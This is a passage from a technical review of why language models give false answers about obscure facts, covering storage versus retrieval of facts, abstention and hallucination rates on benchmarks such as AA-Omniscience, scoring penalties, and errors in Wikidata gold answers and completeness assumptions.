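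Smith and colleagues explain these results by interference. A model represents more concepts than it has separate dimensions for, so their representations overlap. Recalling one concept therefore also picks up some of the others. A fact's signal is stronger when the training text mentions it often, and models with more weights have less interference. The results fit this account, but the researchers acknowledge that the results don't rule out other explanations. OpenAlex counts are an indirect measure, since a topic with more papers has more references to memorise as well as more text about each.

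### Stored facts that a question does not retrieve

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that the strongest models already store most of the facts they get wrong. Their test, WikiProfile (February 2026), contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten tasks. Two of the tasks measure storage by giving a model the original passage, cut off just before the answer. One asks the model to continue the passage, and the other adds a direct question at the end. For the Tarnholt Museum, the passage might describe the harbour and the customs house and stop at "The museum opened in". The fact counts as stored if the model answers correctly in more than half of its eight attempts at either task.

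Four more questions test recall without the passage. Two are direct and two are reverse, with different wordings. For example, a direct question might be where Oasis played their first gig, and a reverse one might be which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A fact counts as recalled only if the model answers all four questions correctly more than half the time. The remaining four tasks are multiple-choice questions.

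Among 13 models, the leading ones, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, stored 95–98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning (generating intermediate text first), they failed to recall 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those they had not stored. This difference supports the claim that reasoning helps models retrieve stored facts, since the questions require no chain of deduction. Even with reasoning, the leading models failed on about 11–12% of all the facts.

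Rarity affected recall more than storage. For Gemini 3 Pro, Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth:

| | Popular pages | Rare pages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |

The definitions exaggerate this contrast. A model counts as storing a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but it counts as recalling the fact only if it passes all four questions. If a model had a 96% chance of passing each recall question about popular facts and an 89% chance for rare ones, and its answers were independent, it would pass all four for 85% of popular facts and 63% of rare ones. The 7-point gap on single questions would become a 22-point gap. Answers to questions about the same fact are not independent, so the true gap per question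 is probably larger than 7 points but smaller than the reported gap.

The storage tasks may also give too much help, so some of the facts counted as stored may be partly inferred. The researchers chose answers that should be hard to guess and turned reasoning off, but a typical passage of about 100 words can still narrow the possibilities. For example, if the passage about the Tarnholt Museum mentions a sailor who died in 1919 and left the museum his collection, 1921 becomes a much better guess.

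The multiple-choice results are harder to explain by missing knowledge, because the models could apparently recognise connections that they could not produce unaided. GPT-5 had a recall rate of 82.9% on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. But when models chose from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

Other experiments suggest that a model's weights can still hold a fact when the model fails to answer a question about it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes training a model on new facts one after another. Some facts were taught through repeated statements. When the model could no longer answer questions about one of these facts, a sentence stating it still kept about 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model first learned the fact. Many of the wrong answers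 gave the most recently learned fact instead.

### How popular facts displace rarer ones

A model can also answer with a popular fact instead of a rare one when the questions about them are very similar. This is probably why GPT-4 gave the wrong author for the 1996 book *Choke*, since only the year in the question distinguished it from the more famous novel with that title.

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025) studies this effect with pairs of facts whose prompts share most of their words but differ in one detail. The more popular fact tends to suppress the rarer one, so the model responds to the rarer prompt with the answer to the popular one. The error rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the two facts' popularity, so it increases as much when the ratio goes from 10 to 100 as when it goes from 1 to 10.

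The error rate in these tests also rises with model size, which seems to conflict with the finding that larger models answer more questions about rare entities correctly. Both results may hold because the tests use pairs that are easy to confuse. A larger model could recall many more facts and still mix up two similar ones more often. An entity's own frequency therefore also seems to be an incomplete measure of difficulty. The Tarnholt Museum might be easy to recall if nothing resembled it, and much harder if a famous museum had nearly the same name.

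### How far the explanations fit together

The explanations are largely compatible because they apply to different situations. If no training document gave the Tarnholt Museum's founding year, a larger model or longer reasoning could not recover it, although either might improve a guess. If a few documents gave it, a larger model might retain it where a small one would not. If the model did retain it, reasoning or a more helpful question might help the model recall it.

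The main cause can therefore change with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. Retrieval failures became a larger share of the remaining errors. The boundary between storage and retrieval is also less sharp than it is in WikiProfile's labels. If overlapping representations interfere with one another, a model could store a fact strongly enough to complete a familiar passage but too weakly to answer a question without that passage.

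The disagreement is about how much each cause matters for very rare entities, and WikiProfile provides little evidence on that. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent. Even the least-viewed fifth of their pages covers only subjects that have a Wikipedia article, whereas fewer than a tenth of the rivers in Wikidata have one in English Wikipedia, and many computer scientists with few citations have none. They also discarded a fact if a model with access to Google Search flagged any of its questions as ambiguous, which may have removed more facts about obscure subjects.

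The 95–98% figure therefore should not be applied to a typical Wikidata record. The best models scored only 22–28% in Li's hardest tier, which suggests that missing or unstored facts still cause many errors there. But Li did not test storage separately, so some of those errors could be retrieval problems.

An open training corpus would allow a more direct test. Researchers could choose entities without Wikipedia articles and find every document that states a given fact about them. They could then ask the model for the fact and, separately, have it complete one of those documents cut off before the answer. If the model gets a fact wrong and no document states it, the error probably comes from missing training text. If several documents state the fact but the model fails both the question and the passage, it probably did not store the fact. If it completes the passage but fails the question,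 it probably stored the fact but could not retrieve it.

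## How much of the rate depends on willingness to say "I don't know"?

Two models with the same knowledge can have very different fabrication rates if one guesses where the other abstains, as GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o did in Li's test. On Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience leaderboard, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also had almost the same accuracy (56% and 55%), but Gemini 3 Pro gave wrong answers to about 40% of all the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 22%.

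Equal accuracy does not quite prove equal knowledge, because a model that guesses more often will sometimes be right by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro may therefore know slightly more than its predecessor. But luck cannot explain much of the difference in wrong answers, because the correct answers on this test are exact names, dates and numbers, which are hard to guess.

### Wrong answers and abstentions by developer

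Li calculated a per-miss rate for the three hardest tiers of Incompressible Knowledge Probes:

| Models | Wrong answers as a share of misses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | 98–99% |
| Smaller Gemma models (Google) | 89–97% |
| Larger Gemma and leading Gemini models (Google) | 10–90% |
| Claude models (Anthropic) | 3–28%, average 11% |
| GPT-5 mini and nano (OpenAI) | 3–4% |

GPT-4.1 almost never abstained, while the Claude models usually did when they lacked an answer. Li calls this split a stable signature of each developer, but OpenAI has models at both ends of the table and Google's range from 10% to 97%. The rate probably depends more on a model's post-training than on its developer. Developers have since replaced many of these models, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

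Abstaining more often can lower a model's accuracy. In the fifth tier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained on 15% of questions and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, on 85%. Overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 51.1% between the two models, both from 2025.

Many of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers must have been right, although Li describes it as bluffing where Sonnet 4 refuses. Overall accuracy is the average of the seven tier scores, so even with perfect scores in the four easiest tiers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have needed to average 36% in the three hardest to reach its overall accuracy of 72.6%. Sonnet 4 answered only 15% of the questions in the fifth tier, so it could not have scored more than 15% there. Its abstentions therefore probably replaced correct answers as well as false ones. Li acknowledges that this cannot be proved, because Sonnet 4 may not have known all the facts that its predecessor did.

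### AA-Omniscience and its current scores

The original AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative publications, revise or remove ambiguous ones, and filter out easy ones. The results are useful here because they separate wrong answers from abstentions for many recent models. Models are also told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. However, the questions do not come from a catalogue, and the published results do not group them by popularity, so the results cannot show how errors change with rarity.

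The main score, originally called the Omniscience Index, subtracts wrong answers from correct ones:

Index = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

The index runs from −100 to 100. A model scores zero if it answers half the questions correctly and half wrongly, or if it abstains on all of them. The separate "hallucination rate" is the share of missed questions that a model answers wrongly instead of abstaining. When the test came out in November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both had 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Each missed 61 of every 100 questions, so Grok 4 gave about 39 wrong answers and GPT-5 about 49. Their index scores were therefore about 0 and −10.

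A new version appeared in October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the results for autumn 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, as the index is now called, with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of only 46. The 22-point difference means that it answered about 22 of every 100 questions wrongly. These were about 69% of the 32 questions it didn't answer correctly, and this percentage is its hallucination rate. Leaving aside partly correct answers, it answered about 90 of every 100 questions and got 24% of those wrong.

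Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. If C is its number of correct answers per 100 questions, then it gave 0.11 × (100 − C) wrong answers. Subtracting these from C must give 54, so C is about 59.

| Approximate results | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, per 100 questions | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong, per 100 questions | 22 | 5 |
| Wrong, as a share of answers | 24% | 7% |
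| Wrong, as a share of misses | 69% | 11% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers, but it also gave more than four times as many false ones. A small part of its score may come from other Claude models, because Anthropic's system sends them questions that are flagged for safety.

The hallucination rate can rise while users receive fewer false answers. On the original version of the test, Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and a hallucination rate of 48% in November 2025, or about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% for Claude Fable 5.1, or about 24 wrong answers per 100. When the newer model failed to answer correctly, it was more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline, compared with the older model, but it failed on far fewer questions.

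Claude Opus 5 followed a similar pattern. The DeepLearning.AI newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported that the model's hallucination rate was 50%, 14 points higher than its predecessor's. Yet The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that its index score was also 7 points higher than its predecessor's. Li's figures for older Claude models therefore no longer support a general claim that Claude models are cautious.

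Developers' own figures can differ greatly from these. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement first put the rate at 4.2%, then at 2% within hours. We can learn little about the model from a difference this large unless the questions, instructions and denominator are the same.

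### Prompts, penalties and reasoning settings

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining, on average, when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
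|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |

A model with a 40% chance of being right about the Tarnholt Museum's founding year should answer if the penalty for a wrong answer is half a point and abstain if it is a full point.

A penalty for wrong answers can influence a model's answers only if the prompt mentions it or the developer trains the model with it in mind. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better. Even a model that could perfectly estimate its chance of being correct would have to guess how high that chance should be before it answers.

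Jackson and colleagues gave every model the same instructions, so their results do not show how much the wording matters. Li's test cannot show this either, because the questions that invite abstention also ask for a different kind of fact from the other questions. A direct test would ask the same model the same questions under different instructions, such as "always give your best guess", "answer only if you are more than 50% sure" and "answer only if you are more than 90% sure".

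Reasoning settings also affect abstention, but the direction varies. Reasoning can help a model recall a fact, or it can lead the model to abstain when its recall is uncertain. Li tested 30 models with and without reasoning. Overall accuracy rose with reasoning in 18 of them, and the average change across all 30 was a gain of 2.3 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, and its accuracy in the sixth tier rose from 16.5% to 46.4%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11 points. Li attributes most such losses to models refusing more often when they reason. If so, a lower score with reasoning may mean fewer false answers as well as fewer correct ones, and we can't tell from accuracy alone which fell more.

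### Abstention in each popularity band

An overall abstention rate can hide the effect of rarity on fabrication. The table below shows two invented models that each answer questions about 100 famous and 100 obscure museums.

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model R, famous museums | 85 | 13 | 2 |
| Model R, obscure museums | 25 | 27 | 48 |
| Model S, famous museums | 85 | 2 | 13 |
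| Model S, obscure museums | 25 | 38 | 37 |

The two models are equally accurate in each band, and each gives 40 wrong answers and 50 abstentions in total. But Model R's fabrications per question roughly double from famous to obscure museums, while Model S's increase nineteenfold. A study that reported accuracy for each band but only one abstention rate for the whole test would show identical results for both models.

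In Li's results, wrong answers made up about 5% of GPT-4o's misses in the fifth tier but about 20% in the sixth and seventh, although the changing mix of questions may explain part of the rise. Li's rates for each developer combine all three tiers, so they do not show whether a model became more or less cautious as the questions got harder.

### Wrong answers against questions attempted

A single test run shows how a model performs at only one level of caution. To compare models fairly, a tester can count wrong answers at many levels. The tester has the model answer every question, then estimates its confidence in each answer, either by asking the model how likely it is to be right or by repeating the question and seeing how often the answers agree. The tester then ranks the answers by confidence and counts the errors among the top 20%, the top 40% and so on.

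Plotting errors against the share of questions attempted gives what researchers call a risk–coverage curve. ("Coverage" in this name means the share of questions attempted, not the contents of a catalogue.) The table shows points on the curves of two invented models, each asked about 100 obscure museums:

| Questions attempted | Wrong answers, Model T | Wrong answers, Model U |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 4 |
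| 40 | 4 | 12 |
| 60 | 12 | 26 |
| 80 | 26 | 43 |
| 100 | 44 | 62 |

Suppose that in ordinary use Model T attempts 80 questions and Model U only 40. Model U then has the lower fabrication rate by every denominator:

- Per question, its rate is 12%, against 26% for Model T.
- Per answer, it is 30%, against 33%.
- Per miss, it is 17%, against 57%.

Model U looks better in ordinary use only because it declines to answer more often. Model T makes fewer errors whenever the two attempt the same number of questions. If Model T also attempted only 40, it would give 4 wrong answers, compared with Model U's 12.

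The last row measures knowledge, apart from lucky guesses, because neither model abstains there. The rows above it also depend on how well each model can tell which of its answers are right. Two models with equal knowledge could have different curves if one was as confident in its guesses as in the answers it knew. Testers studying rare entities should draw a separate curve for each popularity band, because a model may judge its own knowledge well for famous museums and badly for obscure ones.

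Published scores usually give only one point on the curve. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in the original AA-Omniscience, and about 25% of those answers were wrong. We don't know what share would have been wrong if it had attempted only 60%.

Single points can sometimes show that a new model has done more than become cautious. A model that only raises its confidence threshold can lose correct answers but cannot gain any. Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, so GPT-6 Astra must have recalled more facts as well as guessed less often. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved in a different way, giving about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than its predecessor and losing only one correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have become more cautious and lost many correct answers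 as a result.

### Should a wrong answer cost points?

The argument for penalising false answers is that they usually do more harm than abstentions. If a model says it does not know when the Tarnholt Museum opened, the reader can look it up, but a reader given the false date of 1934 may copy it into a guidebook. When they launched AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues argued that models should never make up facts, although an attempt that might fail can still be useful in tasks such as coding. Like the OpenAI researchers, they think that scoring without a penalty rewards guessing. A model that recognises what it does not know is also better at deciding when to search.

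But the size of the penalty is arbitrary, and changing it can change which model ranks first. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by about 9 points if wrong answers aren't penalized and trails it by 8 if each one loses a full point. Jackson and colleagues suggest deducting half a point, which would leave the two almost level, at about 57 and 56. A penalty can also favor models that are of little use. Only three of the 36 models in the original study scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

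Artificial Analysis now includes accuracy and hallucination rate separately in its overall ranking of models, where accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%. A model that always abstained would still receive a third of the credit available for these two measures.

Plain accuracy needs no penalty, and it suits Li's purpose of estimating how much a model has stored. Li tried penalties from zero to two points. The choice hardly changed how well scores tracked model size overall, but it changed the size estimates for some developers' models by a factor of two or three.

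Accuracy also depends on caution, because a model gets no credit for facts it knows but declines to state. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% without reasoning and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, so Li's size estimate fell from about 1.3 trillion weights for the first model to 236 billion for the second. Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals and treats the lower estimate as a minimum.

The best choice for a study of rare entities is to publish the number of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions in each popularity band, so that readers can apply whatever penalty fits their use. A historian who checks every date might accept many wrong guesses in exchange for a few good leads, while the publisher of an automatically written museum guide might prefer a model that leaves most dates blank.

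## How often is the catalogue wrong or the question ambiguous?

A count of wrong answers is only reliable if the gold answers are right and each question fits a single entity. If either condition fails, a judge can label a true answer as a fabrication. (A value can also be missing from the catalogue, but that does not make a claim about it false, and it calls for different treatment.)

### False, outdated and disputed values

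Li found several kinds of problems while auditing the Wikidata questions in Incompressible Knowledge Probes, including false values. Wikidata gave 2015 as the founding year of Makran Medical College in Pakistan, but Wikipedia gives 2017, which Li adopted as the correct answer. Before that correction, a model that answered 2017 would have been marked wrong.

Other values are out of date. Roku, which makes TV streaming devices, moved its headquarters from Los Gatos to San Jose in 2019, but Wikidata still listed Los Gatos. A judge using that gold answer marks Los Gatos as correct and counts San Jose as a fabrication.

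A value can also be correct under a different definition from the one in the question. Wikidata named Susse Frères, the foundry that cast Alberto Giacometti's bronze *L'Homme qui marche I*, as the work's creator. That is defensible if "creator" includes whoever made the physical object, but wrong if the question asks who sculpted the work. Film credits cause similar problems. Wikidata credited the screenplay of *Lady Snowblood* to Kazuo Kamimura, who drew the manga, instead of the screenwriter, Norio Osada.

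Some values are disputed. Wikidata lists Ukraine as the country for Cape Plaka, which is in Crimea. That matches Crimea's internationally recognised status, but Russia has occupied the peninsula since 2014, and a model might reasonably give either country as the answer. Li dropped a similar question about Loaita Cay, a small island in the South China Sea that Wikidata assigned to Vietnam, because China and the Philippines also claim it.

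Finally, a question can be faulty even when the catalogue is right. "In what year was Putnam founded?" came from a correct record for the town of Putnam in Connecticut, but a reader could equally take "Putnam" to mean Putnam County in Florida. Li found this kind of ambiguity more often than any other fault.

### The audit of Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Of Li's 119 changes, 64 added a distinguishing detail such as a country, 51 replaced a question, and 4 corrected an answer. Some replacements were also meant to reduce the number of questions about founding years, so the total is not quite a count of faults. The changes affected either 21% or 35% of the audited questions, depending on how many were audited. Li's paper describes the audit as covering 557 questions in the three hardest tiers, but its breakdown shows 557 Wikidata questions across all seven tiers and only 341 in the hardest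 three.

The audit did not catch everything. An automatic check later flagged another 29 Wikidata questions because at least two records of the same type shared the name in the question. It also flagged 59 computer scientists with a namesake in OpenAlex and one wrong answer from another source. The revised paper leaves out these 89 questions. Removing them changed Li's estimates of model size by less than 5%, so ambiguity had little effect on overall scores. It could matter more within a single tier, because most of the flagged questions were in the harder tiers.

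To find replacements, Li drew new candidates from Wikidata in ten rounds, asked models to answer them, and checked obscure ones on the web. The pass rates differed greatly between properties:

| Property | Pass rate | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| River mouth | 100% | None found |
| Founding year | About 95% | The program read the wrong date field |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | Disputed territory |
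| Film director | 67–100% | Several films share a title |
| Founder | 75% | An organisation instead of a person |
| Creator of a sculpture | About 70% | The foundry instead of the sculptor |
| Creator of a painting | About 70% | Nearly every title fits several paintings |
| Screenwriter | 50% | The author of the story instead of the screenplay |
| Headquarters | 25% | The organisation has moved |

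These percentages come from very few checks. They pool four rounds, in which Li checked 93 candidates and 65 passed. That averages about ten checks for each of the nine properties in the table. If ten out of ten river mouths passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The large gap between river mouths and headquarters is probably real, but the order of properties with similar rates could easily change with more data.

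### Why wrong gold answers make questions look hard

After Li corrected the wrong gold answers, all five affected questions moved from the seventh tier to the fifth. (The paper counts four corrections in one place and five in another.) Li assigns a question to the fifth tier if Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights, answers it correctly and a smaller reference model does not. The facts were therefore not especially obscure. Kimi K2.5 had answered all five questions correctly, but the judge marked its answers wrong because they didn't match the original gold answers.

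Sorting questions by whether models can answer them concentrates faulty questions in the hardest tier. Suppose a builder has 1,000 questions, of which 30 (3%) have wrong gold answers, and sorts them using a model that knows 90% of the facts. The model misses 97 of the 970 sound questions. It also appears to miss all 30 faulty ones, unless it repeats the catalogue's mistake. The hardest tier then contains 127 questions, of which 24% are faulty.

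OpenAlex caused the same problem. Li could not identify a computer scientist for sixteen names in the seventh tier, because the profiles described people in other fields, such as a chemist, a virologist or a radiologist. A model that said it had never heard of a computer scientist with one of these names would have been right but received no credit. Li replaced all sixteen names.

This selection also affects the pass rates in the table, because Li checked candidates on the web only after sorting them by difficulty. A headquarters question with a current gold answer would often have dropped into an easier tier before the check, while one with an outdated answer would have stayed in the harder one. The 25% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that three-quarters of Wikidata's headquarters entries are out of date.

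Grouping entities by page views avoids this selection, but wrong gold answers still distort the comparison between popular and rare entities. They make correct answers look like fabrications, so they lower a model's score most on the entities it knows best. If 5% of gold answers are wrong in both groups, a model that knows 90% of the popular facts and 10% of the rare ones loses about 4.5 correct answers per 100 popular questions and 0.5 per 100 rare ones, so the comparison understates how much less the model knows about rare entities.

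Ambiguous questions tend to have the opposite effect. A model asked about Norwich will probably answer about the city in England, which is marked wrong if the question was about Norwich, Vermont. If questions leave out distinguishing details, models will seem to fabricate more about rare entities with famous namesakes than they actually do.

Wrong gold answers also penalise models for knowing the current facts. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined time-sensitive questions from five older test sets. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the gold answers to these questions differed from the current facts. The search program that supplied the current facts was about 90% accurate, so some of these differences are its errors. On the time-sensitive questions in TriviaQA, GPT-4o mini gave a current answer that conflicted with the gold answer 20% of the time, compared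 with 9% for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B. A model that abstained on all of these questions would have had no fabrications counted against it.

### Errors in the catalogue and errors in the test

Other audits suggest that test builders introduce many of the faults themselves. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected more than 1,000 questions from 16 test sets based on catalogues and similar databases. On average, 57% of the questions in each set had a correct answer. The share ranged from 20% for MetaQA, a set about films, to almost 99% for FreeBaseQA, a set of trivia questions.

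Some of the wrong answers in the question sets are labelling errors, so it does not follow that 43% of catalogue statements are wrong. In one set, the gold answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis was "2005", and in another, the gold answer to whom Bill Clinton's daughter married was Chelsea Clinton. Several of the sets also rely on Freebase, which has not been updated since 2016, so even a correctly labelled question could be out of date.

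Zhang and colleagues then built their own test from current Wikidata, running a database query to confirm each answer. They judged 96% of 300 sampled questions to be accurate. But they started from topics that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important, so the result may not hold for obscure records.

Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026), in *DRBENCHER*, separated errors in the data from errors in the questions. Their program combines facts from Wikidata and specialist databases into questions that require a calculation. Human reviewers rejected 86 of 354 questions (24%):

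| Reason for rejection | Questions |
|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated data | 30 |
| Ambiguous description | 24 |
| Detail invented or overstated by the model writing the question | 19 |
| Wrong entity | 9 |
| Property of a related entity | 4 |

Of the 30 data errors, 22 were in questions about finance, where company figures change every quarter. Only 8 of the other 250 questions (3%) had wrong or outdated data. The count of ambiguous questions is less certain. When two reviewers judged the same question, they agreed 76% of the time. Most of their disagreements were about ambiguity or invented details, and only about a tenth were about outdated data.

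The model that writes the questions can also change the meaning of a correct value. Some Wikidata records list a chemical compound as occurring in an organism, but the model rewrote this as a claim that the organism produces the compound. Seven of the rejected biochemistry questions had this kind of error.

A checking program can make a similar mistake by comparing a true claim with the wrong record. In *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025), a program tried to check 76 claims produced by language models against Wikidata. It could compare 62 of them, and 26 (42%) appeared to contradict Wikidata. In 24 of those cases, the program had matched the claim to the wrong entity. After the matches were checked, only 2 of the 62 claims (3%) still seemed false.

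### Errors in the types of entities

Builders also rely on Wikidata's types to decide which entities to ask about, and these types can also be faulty. Wikidata uses one property to link an individual thing to its type, such as a particular museum to "museum", and another to link a narrow type to a broader one. Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, examined repeated samples of 100 entities from each of six fields. In most fields, at least 40% of the entities had structural faults, such as a record that treats something as both an individual thing and a type. The share was 80% to nearly 100% in fields such as genetics and geography.

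Those figures reflect very strict rules, and Zhao and Takeda caution that breaking the rules does not make the data unreliable. A museum's founding year can be correct even if its types break the rules. The faults matter when they change which entities a query returns. Nishi-Wakamatsu Station, for example, is classed as both a railway station and a human settlement. A builder who queries Wikidata for settlements could get the station and generate a question about when the "town" was founded, with the station's opening year as the gold answer.

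Untidy types also weaken automatic checks for ambiguity. Li's check looks for records of the same type with the same name, so it would miss a namesake filed under a different type.

### Which properties are safe to use?

River mouths are the safest choice in Li's audit if the question includes the river's location. Founding years are nearly as reliable if the question specifies the event, such as a museum's legal founding or its opening to the public. The country of a mountain or lake is usually reliable outside disputed territory, but a model can often guess it from the name, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

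Questions about a film's director are usable if they include the film's year and country. Questions about founders need a list of every acceptable answer, and a check that the database value is a person if the question asks for one. Questions about sculptors and screenwriters need a second source, such as a museum's catalogue or the film's credits. Paintings with common religious titles are best left out unless a date or location identifies a single work.

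Questions about headquarters and office-holders need dates because the answers can change. *SQuIREL* (2026) explains that Wikidata stores both a direct link from an entity to a value and a fuller statement that can include time limits and references. A program that reads only the direct link learns that Roku's headquarters is "Los Gatos", but not when this was true. If the full statement has dates, the builder can ask where Roku had its headquarters in 2018, and the gold answer will stay correct. If it has no dates, the builder should confirm the value from a current source and record when they checked.

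Agreement with Wikipedia is not strong evidence that a Wikidata entry is correct, because Wikidata imports much of its content from Wikipedia and the same mistake can appear in both. Wikipedia also contradicts itself. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) sampled 700 facts from English Wikipedia and confirmed that 23 (3.3%) conflicted with another passage. The true share is probably higher, because their search program may have missed some conflicts. In a larger collection of contradictions from prominent articles, 55% involved numbers, and in 42% of those the numbers differed by only one, often in a date or year. For a founding year, the institution's own history or a document from the time is therefore a better check.

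Comparing models' answers can help decide which questions to check first. Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models from different developers gave to the same questions in the fifth and sixth tiers. On average, the two models gave the same wrong answer only about 2% of the time. So if several unrelated models give the same year, and it differs from the gold answer, the catalogue may be wrong or the question may fit a better-known namesake. Someone should look up the answer before counting those responses as fabrications. Agreement alone is not enough to change the gold answer, since the models may have learned the same error from a widely copied web page.

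## Does a missing record mean that a claim is false?

A catalogue can be accurate and still omit most true facts. When a model makes a claim that a record does not cover, such as the earlier one about the Tarnholt Museum's 300 ship models, the judge needs a rule for interpreting the missing information.

### Three assumptions about missing statements

The closed-world assumption treats every statement missing from a database as false. That suits a company's staff list, because someone who is not on it almost certainly does not work there. The open-world assumption treats a missing statement as unknown. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a small database that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland. The closed-world assumption implies that she was not a citizen of Australia, whereas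 the open-world assumption leaves this unknown. The closed-world answer is correct for Australia, but the same assumption also implies that she was not a French citizen, which is false.

Large catalogues mostly follow the open-world assumption because nobody could enter every fact. The sources that editors copy from have gaps, and many documents exist only on paper. Programs that extract facts from text miss some of them, and volunteers have limited time. For some properties, such as hobbies, a complete list may not make sense. Albert Einstein played the violin, but it is unclear whether his walks were also a hobby.

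However, a judge who applied the open-world assumption strictly could never call an answer false. A record that gives 1921 as the Tarnholt Museum's founding year does not rule out 1934 unless the judge also applies the rule that a museum has only one founding year.

A common compromise, the partial-completeness assumption, applies a similar rule to every property. If a record has at least one value for a property, the judge assumes that it lists all of them, but if it has none, the judge makes no assumption about that property. In the earlier example, the claim that Ivar Holm founded the Tarnholt Museum counted as contradicted because the record names the town council as founder. That verdict depends on assuming that the record lists every founder, since Holm and the council could have founded the museum together.

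### When one value means a complete list

Galárraga, Razniewski and colleagues (2016) tested the compromise in *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases*, using 2015 versions of Wikidata and YAGO, a database built largely from Wikipedia. For properties that can have several values, they showed paid workers the values listed for each of 200 entities and asked them to look for more on four web pages. They kept only the roughly 55% of cases in which all three workers agreed. The table shows how often a list with at least one value was complete.

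| Property | Wikidata | YAGO |
|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 100% | 100% |
| Citizenship | 95% | 97% |
| Spouse | 88% | 84% |
| University attended | 80% | 70% |
| Child | 15% | 36% |
| Employer | Not tested | Not tested |

The result for birthplaces is true by definition, because a person has only one and the researchers therefore counted every record with a birthplace as complete. The figures for spouses and universities are probably too high, because the workers could not find a marriage or degree that the four pages left out. The figure for children is very uncertain and may be based on only a few cases, since the published results imply that only about 4% of people in Wikidata had a child listed.

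The compromise probably works less well for employers than for spouses, since many people have several employers over a career. A record that names one employer may cover only the job that made the person notable, so a judge should not count an unlisted employer as a fabrication without other evidence.

Even for spouses, the share of unlisted names that are fabrications can be much lower than the 88%. Suppose a catalogue lists one spouse for each of 1,000 people, and 120 of those people also had another. A model correctly names an unlisted spouse for 60 of those 120 and invents one for 40 of the other 880. Only 40 of its 100 unlisted names are fabrications, but a judge who used the compromise would count all 100 as fabrications. The compromise therefore works worst for models that have learned many facts the catalogue lacks.

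Adding a date to the question, as with Roku's headquarters, avoids much of this problem. Weikum, Razniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Knowledge*, give the example of Bob Dylan's marriage to Sara Lownds from 1965 to 1977. If the question asks who Dylan was married to in 1970, any name but Lownds contradicts the record. Dates help less with employers, because a person can hold two jobs at once. Some records also give the number of a person's children, which lets a judge check whether the list of names is complete. Wikidata's editors can also state that a property has no value.

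### How much catalogues omit, and whom

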